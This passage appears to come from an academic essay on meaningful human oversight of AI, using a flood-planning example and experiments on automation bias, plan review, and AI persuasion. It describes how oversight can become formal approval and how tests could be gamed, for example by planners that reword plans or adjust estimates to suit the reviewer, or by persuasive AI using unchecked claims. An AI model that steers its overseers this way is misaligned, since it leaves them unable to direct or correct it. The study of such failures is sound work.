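Other parts of the law can govern how a list is made. In August 2025, the Dutch regulator wrote to the tax administration about more than 100 tools, many of which select cases for extra attention. In an annex to the letter, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), it noted that over three quarters of the tools reportedly involved human intervention, and told the administration to check whether that intervention was meaningful. Separately, the administration had to justify its selection criteria objectively and in advance.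 For more than half of the tools, the criteria rested on general experience or had no recorded basis.

This second requirement concerns what reaches the reviewer, but its purpose is to prevent discrimination. It doesn't require the criteria to reflect the aims of the person who uses the list. The training software could rank courses by an accurate and fair measure of how quickly people find jobs, and the list would still omit the afternoon course.

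## Experiments on people who review and approve AI proposals

The legal tests assume that a competent person with enough time, information and authority will notice when software is wrong. Researchers can check this by giving people faulty proposals and counting how many they catch. Such experiments are relevant to tracking, because a reviewer who misses mistakes doesn't make the outcome respond to the facts, and to tracing, because she may misunderstand the system she relies on. They provide much less evidence about whether the options reflected what she wanted.

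### Automation bias before chatbots

Researchers documented automation bias well before people used chatbots at work, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises some of this history. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues found that people doing aviation tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In 2018, Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned towards their earlier practice, so the influence of software can wear off. A 2020 study of dermatologists is more worrying for the tracking condition, because it found that seeing a wrong answer from an AI made their diagnoses less accurate. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a 2012 systematic review that found clinicians deferred to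 automated advice even when it was wrong.

In a 2022 review of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies can therefore make faulty algorithms seem legitimate.

The strength of automation bias varies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Where studies of experts doing such tasks did find bias, the evidence was much weaker. Experiments on online workers may therefore exaggerate how easily software misleads a doctor or an engineer. But a caseworker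 with a daily quota may have more in common with the online workers than with the experts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An interface that takes one click to accept a plan and ten to change it can weaken tracking, even when the reviewer is competent and has the authority to make changes.

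### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, or had decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well at these tasks.

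About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers showed participants what their system favoured, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Even when a system's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

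The generic system still changed who succeeded. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians.

The lesson for tracing is that knowing about a system's bias isn't enough to stop it from affecting a decision. These participants knew what the generic system was biased toward and that the choice was theirs, but the bias still affected the result. The evidence on tracking is more mixed. Before they started, participants said which characteristics they cared about. Their choices reflected these preferences just as much with an AI as without one, but they also reflected the system's bias.

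The experiment is limited because hiring someone to add up numbers is very different from hiring a colleague, and because the advice came from a simple statistical model rather than a chatbot. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation. A real employer's policy might therefore influence hiring decisions more than the software or the recruiter's own view of fairness does.

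Another experiment found much more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés, sometimes with racially biased AI recommendations. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. Their choices leaned the same way as moderately biased recommendations and were only slightly less biased than severely biased ones. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people selected the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time.

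The two experiments differ on how closely people follow advice, perhaps because they used different participants, tasks and ways of presenting the advice. But in both, when the researchers changed the software's preferences, people's decisions moved with them. This is direct evidence about tracking, since the outcome partly tracked the software's reasons rather than those of the person with the final say.

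### Reading an override rate

An override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reject or change. A low rate could mean that the system is good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong, so it is 95% accurate. A reviewer overrides 30 of them, which is 3%. Let *h* be the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and *f* the share of right ones. Then

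0.05*h* + 0.95*f* = 0.03

There are two unknowns and only one equation, so very different reviewers can have the same override rate.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 50) | Right recommendations overridden (of 950) | Override rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 0 | 3% | 98% |
| Careless | 1.5 on average | 28.5 on average | 3% | 92.3% |

The careful reviewer reads every file and finds all the mistakes that the files reveal. She can't find the other 20 mistakes, because they depend on facts nobody recorded. The careless reviewer reads nothing and overrides a few recommendations at random to look independent. Her overrides make the results worse, because the system alone was right 95% of the time.

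The override rate does set an upper limit on how many mistakes a reviewer caught. If she overrode the system 30 times, she can have caught at most 30 of its 50 mistakes. But we can calculate this limit only if we already know how accurate the system is, and she may not have caught any.

A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are judging independently either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment went against clear advice about 45% of the time, but the biased system still changed whom they chose. A recruiter might reject almost half of the recommendations for unrelated reasons and still follow the software's bias toward men in close cases. To judge her independence, we would have to know which recommendations were wrong and whether she rejected those.

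### Plans that looked right

Reviewing a plan is harder than reviewing a single recommendation, because the mistake may be in any of its steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 248 online participants. An agent based on a large language model wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent while it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks, and the agent's initial plans were correct for three and flawed for three.

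The clearest example of a plausible but wrong plan was for a currency exchange with two transactions. The agent could take only one action per step, but the plan put both transactions in the same step, so the agent left one out. None of the participants who had to accept the plan as written got a correct result, yet 80% to 89% of them said they trusted it. Letting participants edit the plan raised the success rate to only 10% to 13%, even though a tutorial had explained how to write the steps.

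Most participants also trusted the other two flawed plans, but this trust was partly justified. The plan for paying off a credit card scored only 3 out of 5 for quality, but the agent completed the payment correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so someone who trusted that plan was usually right about the outcome.

Involving participants in planning did not reliably improve the results. It helped with the currency exchange, but participants also damaged plans that were already correct. In a task about setting alarms, the success rate was 95% when participants couldn't intervene and 75% when they could edit only the plan. Across all six tasks, average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7, and the share of correct results did not differ significantly. Participants who edited plans were no better at judging which ones to trust, and they found the work more demanding.

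Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, but on average their edits made the plans slightly worse. An auditor who counted edits could correctly conclude that these people were closely involved, but not that their involvement improved the plans. The same objection applies to counting overrides.

Correcting the agent while it worked was more useful in one case, a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, being able to intervene at this stage raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. He and colleagues also found that the agent got 235 of 717 tasks wrong, about a third, even when it had a high-quality plan. Approving a good plan was therefore not a good reason to stop watching the agent, although *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent whose plans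 users can edit before accepting them, suggests that planning together could let people watch less closely afterwards.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The participants' misplaced trust is probably less dated, because newer models write more convincing plans. The study bears mainly on tracing. Participants who could edit had the authority and the tools to fix the currency plan, but most didn't understand what the agent would do with it. The study doesn't show whether plans respond to people's own aims, since the researchers supplied the tasks and decided what counted as a correct result.

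One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people who oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied a lot. The flood official could check that each plan stays within 40 million euros, feel that she had been thorough, and never ask where the damage estimates came from. This too concerns tracing, because a person who believes she understands a system has little reason to find out more. A group of 36 is too small a sample to show how common the problem is.

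Software developers sometimes get involved before an agent starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who configure their agents to prevent mistakes they expect, revise the agents' plans, and suggest parts of the solution. This resembles directing an agent more than selecting from its options, so it bears on tracking. But the study is qualitative and can't establish that this involvement improved the plans.

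### Choosing and creating

There is some evidence that people and AI work together better when drafting a plan than when the person picks one from a list. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means that people working with AI did better than the comparison.

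People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended on the task. People with AI showed a loss (*g* = −0.27) when they chose from a fixed set of options, and a gain (*g* = 0.19) when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

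The results also depended on whether people or the AI did better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the same researchers tested bird identification, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, telling all reviewers to overrule it more often would make them more accurate on the birds but less accurate on the hotel reviews.

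The analysis compares different experiments on different problems, so the creation tasks may have differed from the decision tasks in other ways. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, and very few of the experiments divided the work in advance between the person and the AI. This evidence is too weak to settle whether the flood official should draft plans with the software rather than choose among them.

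Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this work for generative AI, which produces text and images. Their analysis covered 420 papers by late October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but still did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. For planning, this finding may be more useful than the difference between choosing and creating, because an official could set the aims and judge the effects on residents while the software did the hydraulic calculations.

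The evidence for dividing the work is exploratory, and studies that divided it may have differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

Both analyses bear on tracking of the facts, to the extent that a higher score means a more accurate result, but they don't measure whose reasons shaped that result. The official might improve the city's score by approving everything without reading it if a planner were better than she is at reducing flood damage, but she would then have given up control.

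### An adviser that argues for its proposal

A planning system that can converse can also argue for the plan it recommends. If it manipulates the official reviewing the plan, the choice may no longer be her own.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such systems can be in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had done an average of eight hours' paid research on the issues. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

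The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

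In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence. AI persuasion can therefore affect what people do with their money as well as what they say.

When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop would do little to help the flood official, because she signs the contract while the argument is still fresh, and the wall will remain long after she stops finding the argument convincing.

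A person can be persuaded and still make her own choice. If the planner gave the official 30 true and relevant facts about river walls, she might understand her choice better and own it more fully. The danger is that she could adopt a false reason, which she would reject if she knew the truth, and still feel well informed. The experiments provide only indirect evidence about this part of tracing. The researchers told the AI to persuade people, which a city would presumably not do. The participants were online volunteers who had no responsibility for the policies and didn't have to choose from a list of plans. An official with years of experience might be harder to persuade, though many officials have to approve plans in fields they don't know well.

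### Aims that the researchers did not vary

None of the experiments described here gave people different aims and then measured whether the AI's options changed to match. The recruitment experiments varied the bias in the advice, He and colleagues varied when participants could intervene, and Hackenburg and colleagues varied who did the persuading. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) comes close by comparing two systems that let people and AI plan together, but they differ mainly in how users can change a plan. One lets users give feedback on selected parts and edit the overall structure. Farzaneh and colleagues studied changed intents, but in a wireless network rather than with people choosing among plans.

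The Joint Research Centre's study comes closest to testing tracking, because it recorded each professional's preferences before showing them any applicants. However, the researchers did not change these preferences, and the advice did not adapt to them. A recruiter who cared most about interviews and one who cared most about education would have seen the same grades for the same two applicants. The study can show whether their reasons affected which applicant they picked, but not whether a system that took those reasons into account would have offered them anything different.

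## Criteria for telling direction from formal approval

An experiment that varied people's aims would need a criterion for success, such as how much the options must change before we can say a person directed the outcome. Critics doubt that meaningful human control can provide this criterion, because the phrase has so many meanings.

### Is the standard too vague to use?

Even supporters of meaningful human control, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, write in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) that its precise meaning "remains an open question" and that their research handbook does not try to settle on one notion. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, notes that there is still no concrete universal definition or common technical standard. It defines meaningful human control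 as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. A driverless car with nobody supervising it would not meet this definition, but it could meet the one that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the philosopher Robbins examined the words "meaningful", "human" and "control" one at a time. For the flood planner, the human could be the official, the council, the software company or the residents. The control could be over the final pick, the list, the data or the ranking rule. Together these make 16 different claims. "Meaningful" adds more, since it could describe the quality of the control, the person's qualifications or how much is at stake. A company could truthfully make one of these claims while a resident understood another.

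Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, thinks the main problem is that people call for human control without stating what it is for. She distinguishes five purposes:

- safety and precision;
- responsibility and accountability;
- morality and dignity;
- democratic engagement and consent;
- institutional stability, where even the appearance of control may help people trust an institution.

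Each purpose calls for a different arrangement. If a city wants safety, Davidovic would have it place people wherever the evidence shows that they prevent the most mistakes, which may not be at the final decision. If it wants to know whom to hold responsible, even an arbitrary assignment could work if it is clear. Dignity, on most accounts, requires a human to be the last link before a machine takes a life. Consent requires the people affected to understand the process well enough to challenge it. The purposes also call for different explanations. Someone concerned only with safety may need to know only when not to trust the system, while a person who must answer for its results needs enough information to form a justified belief about them.

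Whether formal approval is a failure depends partly on its purpose. A signature that changes nothing cannot make a flood plan safer, but it might reassure the public, and it might establish who is legally liable.

These criticisms show that the phrase is ambiguous, but specifying whose control we mean, over what, and for what purpose removes much of the ambiguity. Here, the question is whether a person's reasons shape the options and the choice among them. It remains unclear how much influence is enough, but many useful standards lack an exact threshold, including the standard of "reasonable" care that courts regularly apply.

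### Four properties of the whole system

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews some of engineers' attempts to turn the theory into something they can build. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers a weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part specifies what a human must do. For automated driving, Calvert and colleagues developed a score for the tracing condition, which rates how far each person involved with the vehicle can exert meaningful control. Calvert considers such frameworks too specific to their fields to apply easily elsewhere.

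Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, wanted something more general. This group of engineers, designers and philosophers started from the tracking and tracing conditions and proposed four properties that a system of people and AI should have:

1. It has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays within it.
2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of the system, its context and each other's abilities.
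3. The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property extends the car industry's idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which a car can drive itself. The moral version adds the conditions in which a system ought to operate. An AI flood planner may be able to produce plans for any river with good data, but a city might still rule out using it to choose streets for compulsory purchase before anyone has talked to the residents. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries of the moral domain to stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and much of it is hard to measure. They therefore want people, not the AI, to decide when to depart from the domain, and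 to be free to decide against using the AI at all.

They illustrate the second property with software that scores video job interviews by analysing applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. Employers and applicants need compatible ideas of what "competence" or "teamwork" means in that job, and the software's scoring has to fit those ideas. In the flood case, a mismatch could arise over "damage" if the official means the loss of people's homes and the planner counts only insurance claims.

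The third property limits how much responsibility we can place on a person:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for what they have authority over, and have authority only over what they are able to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply this principle to a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on an AI's recommendations. She keeps her authority but may lose the ability to use it, because she no longer takes part in assessing candidates. Her employer can fix this by involving her properly in the assessment or by making her responsible for less, but not by giving her a more impressive title.

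Under the fourth property, anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know that they are responsible for it, and when something goes wrong, investigators should be able to find the decisions that led to it. Unlike the 2018 definition of tracing, this requires records. After the Minab strike, for example, investigators would need to know who gave the site its military label, and whether that person realised that others would use it to choose targets.

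Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system that completely lacks one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. They don't claim that having all four is sufficient, and they leave open how much of each is enough. They also warn that people can consciously use a well-controlled system for unethical ends.

The properties don't require a set of options to reflect the aims of the person choosing from it. A planner could stay within its moral domain, use the word "damage" as the official does, obey her commands and record everything, yet still rank plans only by avoided damage per euro. The domain sets limits for everyone who uses the planner, but within those limits, the official's own aims may have no effect on what she sees.

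### Four conditions on the overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead of the system. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has:

- causal power, so that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about her situation, including what would reduce the risk;
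- self-control, so that she can decide on any available action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

The first three conditions make an overseer morally responsible, and the fourth makes her effective as well. Someone who oversees university admissions and deliberately marks down people of colour whom the software ranked highly is fully responsible but not effective. An overseer can lack self-control through no fault of her own, for example if watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

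Sterz and colleagues also use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference. Their examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. An unattractive option is still real, so the flood official's power to reject all three plans and leave the river as it is would count as real, although it gives her no way to get the plan she wants.

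In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. If the same is true of officials, limiting them to pseudo-options could weaken tracing as well as tracking, since people who feel unconnected to a result have less reason to learn about it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops with experts in psychology and computer science, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

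Because these conditions aim to reduce risk, they cover less than direction does. An overseer could stop every dangerous flood plan and still have no influence on which safe plans the planner offers. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique that restricts a person's options. An AI proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it without asking a person. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people and AI together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. But the technique requires a correct answer, and nobody can guarantee that a list includes the right flood plan until someone has specified what the plan should achieve.

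Liu and Xu come closer to direction. They give people the power to define an AI system's goals and the power to reject or alter its output in crucial decisions. Even if the official had both powers, her goals could have no effect on the options if the planner did not use what she typed in and she could only accept or refuse the list it produced.

### Five tests for a set of options

None of these works contains a test designed for sets of options. The following list combines their ideas with the counterfactual test for tracking. This combination is new, and nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

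| Question | What to measure | Condition it serves | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the options change when the stated aims change? | The difference between lists made with and without an aim, beyond chance variation | Tracking of her reasons | Reword or reorder the same plans |
| Can she reject every option, revise one or add her own? | What happens to the final plan when she does each of these | Tracking of her reasons | Provide buttons that do nothing, or make them slow to use |
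| Can she explain why she chose this option over the next best? | Whether her choice changes when the fact she cites changes | Tracking of her reasons, and tracing | Copy the planner's own summary |
| Does she notice a planted bad option? | The share of planted faults she catches and of sound plans she wrongly rejects | Tracking of the facts, and tracing | Plant obvious faults, or warn her in advance |
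| Did she have enough time and authority? | Her workload, and what happened to people who refused earlier plans | Both | Leave files open on the screen, or point to a job description |

The test of stated aims needs a baseline because some planners give different lists for the same request. Suppose a tester makes the same request 20 times, and 18 of the lists include a river wall. If the tester then asks 20 times for an open riverbank and only three lists include a wall, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The tester should compare the plans' effects, such as how many households they would move, because a planner could rename a wall a "green river edge". Testers should also choose some aims that the software company would not expect. Otherwise, the company could prepare good lists for popular aims and leave the rest of the planner unchanged.

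A planner can also respond too much to the official's aims. If she asks for no buyouts and the planner then raises its estimate of the damage the wall would prevent from 100 to 130 million euros, it is adjusting the estimate to suit her. Her aims should affect which plans the planner presents and how it ranks them, but not its estimates for each plan.

The official could test whether she can add an option by entering a plan she knows to be feasible and checking that the planner analyses it as thoroughly as its own. If analysing a new plan takes three weeks and the council votes in two days, she cannot in practice add one. To test whether she can revise an option, she could move the proposed wall ten metres back from the river and see whether the cost and damage estimates change.

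Asking an official why she chose a flood wall over the next best option is a harder test than asking why she chose the wall. She can learn from any decent summary that the wall reduces flooding, but storage does that too, so this doesn't explain her choice. She should answer before she reads the planner's explanation, and the tester should then change the fact she cited. If she says she prefers the wall because it is quicker to build, she should reconsider when told it would take six years. When two options are on a par, she can pass by naming the priority she or the council has adopted, without proving that the other option is worse.

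Testers who plant faults in some plans also need to include sound plans, or an official could pass by rejecting everything. They need to plant many faults, because an official who would miss 26% of them still has about a one in 20 chance of catching ten in a row. A perfect score on ten faulty plans is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Testers should also sometimes remove a good plan from the list and see whether the official asks about it, since a missing plan is harder to notice than a faulty one. An official who catches the planted faults but never asks about missing plans has shown only that she can check the plans she is given.

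Time and authority are not enough, and a duty to justify decisions can have mixed effects. Sterz and colleagues suggest that feeling accountable may make overseers more attentive, but that they may avoid overriding a system if each override requires a written justification that they would struggle to give. An employer could ask for equally long reports from people who accept recommendations, at least for a random sample of cases, so that agreeing isn't always easier.

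Adding the results into a score would be a mistake. Someone could do well on everything except the test of stated aims, and a score of four out of five would hide that her aims had no effect on the list. The explanation and planted-option tests mainly distinguish selection from formal approval. The tests of changing the aims and of adding or revising plans show whether she can also direct the outcome.

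*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) offers a single measure of how meaningful a person's involvement is, estimated from their causal responsibility for the outcome. This measure could help designers identify jobs in which a person has little effect. But we would still need to know how the person's reasons entered the process, because an official who rejects plans at random has a large effect, while one whose aims the planner already follows may hardly need to intervene.

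### Three officials who choose the same plan

Imagine that Ines, Jonas and Marta, officials in three similar cities, all choose plan B, a buyout of 200 households that avoids 120 million euros of damage. In each city, a survey shows that 180 of the 200 households would gladly sell.

Ines receives a one-page summary with plan B at the top and signs it in two minutes. Jonas spends two days on his list, which contains plans B, A and C because his planner ranks everything by avoided damage per euro. He reads the survey, questions an engineer about the forecasts, and picks B. Marta first tells her planner that she wants the riverbank to stay open and the farmland to stay in use. It offers her B, C and E, but C would flood farmland, so she sends the list back. The new list contains B and E, the plan to raise houses above flood level. She chooses B because it avoids 50 million euros more damage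 and most of the households want to sell.

| Test | Ines | Jonas | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options change with her or his aims | No | No | Yes |
| Can reject, revise or add | Can reject, but never considers it | Can reject, but not revise or add | Can do all three, and sent one list back |
| Reason for B over the next best | "The system recommended it" | Avoids 20 million euros more damage than A, and most households want to sell | Avoids 50 million euros more damage than E, and most households want to sell |
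| Planted plan with an impossible damage estimate | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Time and authority | Authority, but only two minutes | Both | Both |

The three files contain the same plan and the same kind of signature, but they would have differed if the survey had shown that 180 of the households wanted to stay. Ines would still have signed the buyout. Jonas would have taken the wall, the best plan on his list that moves nobody. Marta would have taken plan E, which also leaves the riverbank open. Plan E would prevent 30 million euros less damage than the wall, and some residents might think she had chosen badly. Direction means that the result follows her reasons, even if they are not the best ones.

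Jonas would probably satisfy the legal factors, because he has authority, competence, time and information, and he really considers the decision. A strict auditor could object that nobody told him about plans D and E, but by information the regulators mostly mean facts about the case, not options that the software left out. He fails the tracking test, however, because his list stays the same whatever he wants for the city. Whoever chose the ranking rule, whether the council or the software company, is directing, and Jonas is only selecting from the list.

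If only five plans were feasible, this would be easy to fix, since the planner could show Jonas all of them. With 5,000, it would have to filter them, and he would need to influence how it did so.

The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose Marta spends January working out her aims with residents, and the planner follows them closely. In March, one plan is clearly the best by those aims, and she approves it in two minutes. The outcome depends on her reasons, but under the ICO's approach to recruitment, careful work on the criteria months earlier would not make her involvement in the final decision meaningful. Which result matters more depends on why she is there. Her work in January matters more if she is there to make the city's plan reflect a considered policy, but somebody has to check the plan carefully in March if the purpose is to catch a mistake that would cause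 one family to lose its home.

### AI that leads research

Two AI companies have described working arrangements that raise the same questions. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI added that people direct this work and "still set our research priorities".

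People who set the priorities and let AI do the experiments could be directing the research much as Marta directs her city's plan. To find out, we would need to know whether different priorities would lead the AI to propose different experiments. We can't learn this from the share of work that Claude leads or the length of the tasks that OpenAI's system can do. The 26% figure would be the same whether Claude's supervisors studied every proposal or approved them all unread. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to produce the ratings.

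A more useful figure from OpenAI is that more than half of successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). This is some evidence that people can and do revise the work. Like an override rate, though, it doesn't show why people intervened. A researcher may have restarted a crashed program or changed the purpose of the experiment.

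Neither measure shows whether supervisors can explain why they funded one experiment rather than the next best, or whether they would notice a planted flaw. An outside study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), gives a little evidence on the second point. Agents were given research questions from two unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. So people who know a question very well can refuse unconvincing work from an AI. But these are only two cases, and a supervisor with dozens of agents to check won't know each question as well as its author does.

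Whether people set the priorities also depends on where those priorities come from. If a research director asks an AI for ten promising directions and picks three, she is again choosing among AI-generated options, at a higher level. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, discusses how such early influence can go unnoticed. He argues that ethicists who write with AI should publish a record of where they followed the models and where they overrode them, and he did so for his own paper, which models drafted under his direction. He thinks that even honest authors tend to understate the AI's role. They may define "substantial" help loosely, forget early help, compare themselves with someone who accepts everything the AI writes, or describe the process vaguely. Loi bases this on reasoning about incentives and doesn't measure how often it happens.

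AI companies may have more mixed incentives, since a high figure for work led by AI could impress investors but worry regulators. The kind of record Loi proposes would help with both. Companies could also run a simple experiment and publish the results. They would change one research priority for a randomly chosen half of their agents, then have people who don't know which agents were changed compare the two groups' proposals.

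### When nobody can understand the plan

All these tests assume that somebody can understand the options well enough to judge them, which may not always be possible. Suppose a planner proposes to control the river with 4,000 small gates that an AI opens and closes every few seconds. In simulations, this avoids 150 million euros of damage, but no engineer can understand why the gates move as they do.

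Tracing requires someone to understand what a system can do and what effects it may have, which is possible even if nobody knows how it produces them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen what it did to patients. If engineers can test the gates on a small tributary for several years and establish how the system behaves in ordinary floods and what happens when it fails, the official may know enough to approve it. She could say what would change her mind, such as a single failure in which the gates made a flood worse.

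The case is harder when nobody can predict or limit the effects either. The tracing condition then fails, and approving the plan would be a formality however long the official thought about it. That alone doesn't rule out using the plan, because tracking and tracing are conditions for meaningful human control, and it takes a further argument to show that such control is required. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, since an automated car never drives drunk. On Davidovic's account, a city that wants human control only for safety should use whatever works best, which could be the gates if there were good evidence for them. But a city that can't predict the effects will rarely have such evidence, and good average results would not be enough for residents who have a right to challenge the decision.

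Baum and colleagues want organisations to wait in such cases, and they are stricter about AI agents. They consider the decision whether to deploy an agent part of the overseer's job, and they think it is morally impermissible to deploy a high-risk agent that nobody can oversee. They leave open whether doing so would also break the EU's AI Act, which requires oversight in proportion to the risks.

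In many cases, the duty can move to an earlier stage. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, some of which act too fast for anyone to control at the time. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's "boxed autonomy", as Calvert describes it, a person similarly confines a weapon to certain limits before it operates. Baum and colleagues find a precedent in Sheridan's work on how people supervise automated machinery. On his account, a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the result. When monitoring becomes impossible, the supervisor must do more of the work through planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

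The official could require every plan in a set of options to be reversible, to be buildable in stages, or never to put more water into a street than an ordinary flood would. She could also ask for the best plan that an independent engineer can check. If that plan avoids 120 million euros of damage and the gates avoid 150 million, she knows that choosing a plan people can understand means about 30 million euros more damage. She or the council can decide whether to accept that without understanding the gates, provided the estimate of 150 million is credible.

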